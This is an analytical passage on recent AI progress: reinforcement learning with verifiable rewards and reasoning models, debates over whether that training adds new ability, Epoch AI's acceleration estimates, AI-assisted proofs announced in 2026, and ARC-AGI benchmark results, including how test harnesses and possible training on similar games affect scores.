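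In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to propose improvements to language models, rewarding it for good changes to architecture, training objective or optimisation. Testing every proposal with a real training run would have required about 25,600 runs and cost more than $16 million, so they had another language model predict most of the results and periodically ran the most promising proposals to check the predictions.

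On tasks the trained model had not seen in training, its proposals for ordinary language models lowered error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.007 for proposals from GPT-6-sol, a frontier model without this training. About 39 per cent of the trained model's proposals made results worse. Even a small fall in error can match the effect of a fair amount of extra compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, cutting reducible error by 5 per cent has the same effect as using about 1.7 times the compute.

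Each of Lin and colleagues' tasks fixes the model size and training budget, and the reward depends on the predicted improvement at that budget. The results therefore don't show whether a method has a better constant or a better exponent, and the training favours changes that bring immediate gains. In the invented example, a system trained this way on a budget of a thousand units would learn to avoid method 2. To reward a better exponent, researchers would have to test each proposal at several sizes. This would multiply the computation needed, and Lin and colleagues used predictions because testing already took so much.

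## Reasoning models as a test case

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models extend the older method, keeping the transformer and its pretraining. They are the most recent large change of method at the frontier, and the best recent test of whether a new method achieved something that more scale would not have. Comparisons at equal compute usually rank methods by how well the trained models predict text. The new method would have done badly on that measure, because it doesn't aim to improve prediction.

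### Learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works roughly as follows:

1. The training software picks a problem whose answer a program can check.
2. The model writes a group of attempts. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
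3. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The software turns each reward into an "advantage", which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in the other attempts less probable. A limit keeps the model from changing too much in one round.

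If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. When a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts will include a success. The method therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

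The reward depends mainly on the result, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, without human-written solutions to imitate. During training, its accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its attempts also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its own work.

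Transformer points out that most of the knowledge in reasoning models still comes from pretraining, and that the models struggle in open-ended situations where no program could determine which move was right.

### Spending compute on the answer

Test-time compute is the compute a trained model uses while it works on a problem. The model can use it to write a longer chain of reasoning, which supplies the sequential steps that a single pass lacks. It can also use it to make many attempts in parallel. A majority vote, a second model that scores the attempts, or a program that checks them then selects the answer.

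OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports AIME results for several of these methods. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, averaged 12 per cent. o1 scored 74 per cent with one attempt, 83 per cent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, both in reinforcement learning and at test time, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute.

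Extra attempts help much more when there is a way to recognise a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open model a set of real software faults to repair. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them in one attempt and 56 per cent within 250 attempts. Automated tests identified the successful repairs. On mathematics problems without such a checker, correct answers also kept appearing with more attempts, but choosing the answer by majority vote stopped improving results after a few hundred attempts.

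Test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, can partly replace training compute. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra test-time compute could make a small model outperform one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved sometimes. On the hardest problems, which the small model almost never solved, more pretraining was the better use of compute.

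Running models is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. Even if the cost of the underlying compute fell only fourfold a year, their more conservative rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years.

### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change of pace in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on release. Epoch AI fitted the records with two straight lines that meet at a date T:

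score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here b is the yearly gain before T, and b + c is the yearly gain after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for T and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.9 times as fast (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.1). When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines scored better than one in 90 per cent of samples on one standard criterion and in about 80 per cent on a stricter one. It did not compare them with a smooth exponential curve, which would describe progress that had been accelerating all along.

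At first sight, the timing of the break doesn't fit reasoning models very well. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and more than three weeks after the end of the estimate's 90 per cent interval. The record score had also started rising faster before that release. It went up by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by five points in under seven weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model. However, the uncertainty in Gemini 1.5 Pro's score is larger than that five-point rise.

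But two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose reasoning models raised scores by J points at once and also increased the trend's slope by c points a year. A line through the later scores, extended backwards, would meet the old trend J/c years before the jump. With c at about 7.1, a jump of three points would move the estimated break back by five months, from September to April. The April date is therefore compatible with a cause in September, though it doesn't establish one.

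Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump in capabilities when it compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. It judged each curve by how well it predicted scores it had not been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the research organisation METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. One line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models fitted all three best, with a jump between the lines and the reasoning-model line two to three times as steep.

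The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not trained models for such conditions, but the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year, which is too little to detect a modest change.

These results link the speed-up to reasoning models but don't show which part of the method caused it, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and heavier use of test-time compute all spread within a few months. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. One would expect that pattern if the training caused the gains, but it is also a reason to doubt that progress in other skills sped up as much.

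Comparing pairs of models comes somewhat closer to an experiment. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as its ordinary chatbot, V3. According to estimates in Epoch AI's data, the extra training raised total compute by about 18 per cent, from 3.4 × 10^24 operations to 4.0 × 10^24. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 minutes for R1, though the uncertainty ranges overlap a great deal.

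OpenAI also scaled up pretraining in the same period. GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025, did not have o1's kind of reasoning training. It scored 137.2 on the index, compared with 129.8 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 142.3 for o1, which had come out two months earlier. The ranges for GPT-4.5 and o1 do not overlap. OpenAI has not published the compute behind either model, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is the best public evidence that scaling up pretraining was not improving models as much as reasoning training was.

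### New ability, or the same ability made reliable?

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1 per cent of independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. A model that seems unable to solve a problem may therefore be able to solve it, but only rarely. Training that raises the success rate from 1 to 90 per cent looks like a new ability on a test that allows one try, but makes almost no difference on a test that allows several hundred.

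*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, used this idea to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested several families of open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the "base" models, which had not had reinforcement learning, overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 tries each, the base model solved every problem its trained version solved, plus four more.

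Training can make a model more reliable but less varied, so that the base model overtakes it when both get many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises the rate to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With one try per problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 5. With 14 tries the base model is just ahead, and with 100 it averages 99 per cent while the trained model stays at 50.

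Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and is limited by it. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher.

One objection is that a model given many tries can guess the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading some of the successful solutions, and they found the same crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. But Xumeng Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, counted a try as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On AIME problems, a trained 32-billion-parameter model then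 stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries they tested. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, which introduces its own errors.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia objected in *ProRL* (2025) that most experiments stop the training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took measures to keep its attempts varied. Accuracy on one try rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles. The trained model also succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many tries it had. One of these was boxnet, a puzzle that was not in the training data.

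*ProRL* is good evidence that this kind of training can take a model beyond what it could do at the start, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, the share of problems solved within 128 tries stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The largest gains came where the starting model was weak. DeepSeek had also already distilled R1's reasoning into the starting model, so it wasn't a plain base model.

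Some of the narrowing seems to come from the particular training algorithm. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck found in 2025 that DeepSeek's algorithm reinforces solutions that are already probable and does little to reinforce rare correct ones. After they gave unlikely correct proofs a larger reward, the model solved more theorems when it had many tries.

Another remedy is to train on problems in a better order. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because easier problems can raise a model's success rate on harder ones enough for it to learn from them. Suppose a problem requires five steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 tries, so a group of 16 attempts almost never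 contains a success to learn from. If training on simpler problems raises the success rate on each step to 80 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 33 per cent of the time, and nearly every group contains a success.

Mohammad Hossein Amani and colleagues used a similar method in 2025. They showed the model the first part of a correct solution and revealed less of it as the model improved. The method worked on an artificial task based on parity, the light-switch problem that is hard for transformers to learn, but ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation both failed on it.

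The word "bounded" also needs care, because a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so any base model could in principle write any proof. If a proof has 1,000 tokens and the base model would choose each one with probability 0.9, it would write that exact proof about once in 10^46 tries, which is far more than any laboratory could run. Raising that probability to one in ten would therefore count as reaching a new level. Experiments by Yue and colleagues show that much of the measured gain is smaller than that, at least in models of modest size trained for a modest time.

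### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

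The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. Wrong answers in the key would have lowered scores in 2025. But even if 42 per cent of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect model could still have scored 58 per cent, so the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

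Reinforcement learning suits problems with checkable answers, and all Tier 4 problems are of this kind. Research mathematicians also have to write proofs and decide which questions are worth asking. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced results relevant to writing proofs.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had settled one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth external force and forms a shrinking, stretching vortex. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite.

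An unreleased model found the proof, running as about 10,000 agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

The agents built on each other's work and people steered the effort, so this was much more than repeated guessing. After a success on a related problem, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems to this one. They used software to gather the best ideas from each group, passed those ideas to the others, and swapped in a better-trained version of the model partway through.

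A second program then translated the argument into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. This check guarantees that the stated theorem follows, but people still have to confirm that it is the theorem they care about. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days later, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's prize process was deliberately unhurried. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

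Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

More claims followed, and outsiders have checked them to very different degrees:

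- On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. It warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.
- On 26 October it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in as little space as possible, in every number of dimensions. The same day it announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be. It released the output for experts to study, and Genewein and colleagues still describe the second result as a candidate refutation.
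- It also claimed half of another Millennium problem, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI had not yet shared the 1,147-page written proof. The other half, known as the mass gap, remains open.
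- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran its 17 million lines of Lean through several checkers, and that every step was valid.
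- The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. In late November Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* said that nobody outside the team had checked it.

The Riemann proof was better supported than the new Navier–Stokes paper, but neither had been fully checked. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that no one outside the two teams had reported confirming that the formal statements matched the actual problems. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was still 98 or 99 per cent certain that the Riemann proof was correct. The Navier–Stokes paper also depended on an unreleased numerical certificate.

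### What is left of the imitation ceiling

An open problem has no published solution to copy. If even one of these proofs is correct, a system that began by predicting human text has produced a proof that no person had written down. The strong form of the ceiling argument, that such a system can only reproduce what people already know, is then false in mathematics.

These reasoning models were trained only partly by imitation, so their results don't rule out weaker claims about the limits of imitation, such as the claim that pretraining alone would not go past human level.

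Much of the material also came from human mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s, which suggests that it took an enormous amount of skilled labour more than a new kind of thought. Witten knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off.

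For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge could not yet fully explain. Understanding AI also mentions a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, which mathematicians are still examining. If the draft is correct, people could also solve the problem without AI at the time.

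It is also unclear how far the ability extends. Lean can check every step of a proof exactly, and few other fields have a comparable test. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. A proof shows what a system can do where checking is easy, but it is much weaker evidence about business strategy or laboratory science, where it may take months to discover that an idea is wrong.

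### A new idea, or another axis for scaling?

Supporters of new research can reasonably count reasoning models as a success. In 2023 the standard method was pretraining followed by light tuning for helpfulness, and scaling it meant adding text and parameters. Reasoning models added training on the model's own checked attempts at problems, which changed both the training data and what was rewarded. The scaling law for prediction error doesn't capture the resulting gains, because the new stage was not designed to lower that error. Judging by GPT-4.5, a laboratory that only scaled up the 2023 method would probably have fallen behind within months.

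The scaling camp can reply that the ingredients were old. Reinforcement learning dates back decades, and researchers had published work on chain of thought and majority voting by 2022. The change was that pretrained models had become good enough to succeed sometimes. A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so the method could not have worked on hard mathematics before pretraining had reached a certain scale. Once it worked, laboratories improved it largely by spending more on training and then on test-time compute. The Navier–Stokes effort, with its 10,000 agents, is hard to imagine without that spending.

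Each account is true of a different stage. The change of method was orthogonal to scaling when it arrived, and scaling took over afterwards. In the dispute about whether to replace the transformer, the episode favours keeping it. Research-level mathematics looked like a weakness of language models in mid-2025, and extensions largely removed that weakness in little over a year, without a new core. This inference has one large gap, because OpenAI's announcement does not describe the architecture or training of the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. If that model used a different core, the result would favour replacing the transformer.

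The scaling account can also be tested over the next few years. When a new training stage starts small, a laboratory can enlarge it very quickly. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, and reports that xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4, three months later, implied about 100 per cent. A stage that already takes half the compute budget can't grow tenfold again unless the whole budget grows too, and training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If the speed-up since 2024 came mainly from enlarging this new stage, progress should slow down. It had not slowed by September 2026, when Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on the capabilities index, 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, much the same pace as in the first two years after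 the break.

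## The ARC tests, built to resist scaling

Developers can raise a model's score on most benchmarks by training it on more text or more practice problems, so a higher score doesn't show that the model would cope with something unfamiliar. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test to prevent this. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of visual puzzles that most people find easy and where general knowledge is little help. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded a non-profit, ARC Prize, which has released two harder versions. After years in which larger models barely improved on the first version, AI systems scored close to 90 per cent on it in 2024. They have now scored above 90 per cent on the second and third.

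### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or write it into the program. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

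Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has prepared for. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same standard at a new game, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

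An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second is identical except that the black squares inside any closed green loop are yellow. The solver then gets a new grid, in which some lines form loops and others have gaps, and has to apply the rule and get every square right. Random guessing is hopeless because a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours has 10^100 possible versions.

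Each puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize does not publish the puzzles it uses for official scores. Solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as an understanding of objects, counting and simple geometry.

### Five years of low scores

Chollet designed the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, to rule out memorised answers. The winner of the 2020 contest solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, the best scores were still around 34 per cent in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. ARC Prize reports that language models answering directly scored only 0 per cent in 2020 (GPT-3) and 5 per cent in 2024 (GPT-4o).

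Scaling raised scores on the ARC tests far less than on most other tests, partly because of how people used the models. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, then selected from those that reproduced the examples. Its score rose to about 50 per cent on a public set of puzzles, so the model already had much of the necessary ability. The scoring may also have hidden some gradual progress, since one wrong square fails the whole puzzle.

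OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made the largest jump in December 2024. It scored 75.7 per cent on a lower compute setting, and Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* reports a record 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize first put the cost of the lower setting at about $20 a puzzle, which implies about $3,400 for the higher one. ARC Prize later suggested that the true figure for the higher setting was perhaps ten times as much.

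OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53 per cent at medium effort. That is still about ten times GPT-4o's score, so most of the improvement did not depend on the earlier version.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March. Its designers left out puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple rules, and added ones in which several rules interact or which rule applies depends on the context. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts. ARC Prize said the test exposed a lack of abilities that don't "spontaneously emerge" when models get bigger.

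At first the scores supported this. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists 0.0 per cent for Claude 3.7, at 12 cents a puzzle, and 1.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, at less than half a cent. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0 per cent. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best entry in that year's public contest scored 24 per cent, on limited hardware and without access to commercial models. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent, and in September OpenAI's own table listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.0 per cent.

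Chollet wanted to measure efficiency as well as accuracy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the tests, found that some with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

### Very small rivals

Two tiny systems gave supporters of new architectures some encouragement in 2025. In June, Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. It learned from about 1,000 puzzles without pretraining on text. HRM contains two recurrent networks. The fast one runs for several steps, the slow one uses the result to update its state, and the fast one starts again. The whole system then revises its draft answer, up to 16 times. Its inventors reported a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, higher than some far larger reasoning models at the time.

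ARC Prize investigated where this performance came from in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025. HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two-speed design, but repeatedly revising the draft made a large difference.

HRM had also trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not on the puzzles' answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, HRM's score on the public set fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. Most of what HRM learned was therefore specific to those puzzles and did not carry over to others.

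Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's research laboratory in Montreal, then simplified the design. Her paper on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) won first place among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 contest. TRM is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It stores the puzzle, a draft answer and a scratchpad of numbers. It updates the scratchpad six times and then the draft once, and repeats this cycle three times in each round. One round therefore uses 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 layers of computation, and the maximum of 16 rounds uses 672. Like a looped transformer, TRM reuses very few weights over many sequential steps. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading language models that year.

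But recursion may not be essential. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Its training data also included the worked examples of the test puzzles. He reports that it matched both recursive models on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

Even a program without a neural network can compete with systems of this size. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that their program scored 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the contest the previous year, it reached 31.5 per cent on the leaderboard.

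None of these systems can do the range of tasks a language model can. TRM also solves hard Sudokus and mazes, but it needs separate training for each kind of puzzle and can't follow an instruction or write a sentence. HRM-Text, a language model with a related design, has so far matched only fairly small open models. The tiny systems' main strength is that they learn from about a thousand puzzles, while frontier models train on trillions of words. This counts heavily in their favour under Chollet's formula, though 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 is not much skill.

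### Games without instructions

The first two versions give the solver all the evidence at once. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small games with no instructions and no stated goal. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and then plan how to reach it. The designers wanted to exclude systems that can analyse a fixed set of examples but can't explore.

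*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the measure as action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact with it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human moves / AI moves)^2, up to a maximum of 1

The human move count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needed ten times as many moves would score 1 per cent, but ARC Prize planned to stop systems at about five times the human count, where a completed level is worth 4 per cent. Allowing for the extra weight on later levels, a total of 0.5 per cent therefore means that a model completed at most an eighth of them, so the early models were failing most levels rather than just playing slowly.

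The best score at the launch was first reported as 0.37 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ARC Prize later revised the best result to 0.50. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found no improvement in the next models, but scores then rose very quickly. These are results from ARC Prize's own test software:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
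| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Alberto Romero noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored over 90 per cent on both earlier versions of the ARC tests. Success at static puzzles therefore did not automatically carry over to games.

ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly identified what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

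In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this vindicating because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. If Astra is still a transformer, training gave it an ability that many of his allies expected only from a different design.

### The harness gap

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize published results for Astra with two of them on 3 September. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The model was the same, but the scores and costs were very different:

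| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning effort costs less because the model solves the games in fewer moves. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter run still scored 96.7 per cent, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8. That gain is still very large and must come from the model, while the remaining 37 points of Astra's 99.9 come from memory.

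OpenAI had already raised the issue with its previous model. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Its overall score with these settings was 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The official score of 7.8 per cent may not be a matching baseline, since 38.3 is nearly five times as high and OpenAI claims a tripling. Either way, a model could score low on the official test because it kept losing its reasoning, even if it was able to learn the game.

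Some harnesses contain a person's solution to the problem. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Chollet excludes harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them and their cost. By that standard, Astra's 99.9 per cent is a fair result. Nvidia's harness, with which Opus 5 cleared every level, is harder to judge without knowing how much its builders tailored it to the games.

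In the scaling debate, a general memory of this kind counts as an extension, because it adds no parameters or training compute and leaves the core of the model unchanged. It improved Astra's result more than raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum did, and it made the test cheaper to run.

### Training for the test

Laboratories may also have trained their models on games like those in the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. A developer could build many similar games and reward a model for exploring, finding rules and recovering from mistakes, without seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers this plausible, though Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain. ARC Prize attributes the gain to stronger logical reasoning.

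Guanghan Ning's private benchmark Witness, also made of interactive puzzle games, is a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. But when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though he can't tell from his results what data Anthropic used.

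Practice is a legitimate way to acquire a skill, but it makes the score a weaker measure of intelligence as Chollet defines it. His formula divides by a system's prior knowledge and experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves within the game. A model that has practised on a million similar games scores the same as a person who has played none if both need the same number of moves. A perfect score therefore shows that a system learns the last part of the task efficiently, but not how much preparation it needed.

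### What Chollet says now

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and that ARC Prize confirmed the result. The article does not specify the harness, and the score is only 0.1 percentage points above September's 99.9 per cent. TecStudio also reports that the model did no better than its predecessor on an independent coding index, and that users complained of repeated steps and strange questions during long tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

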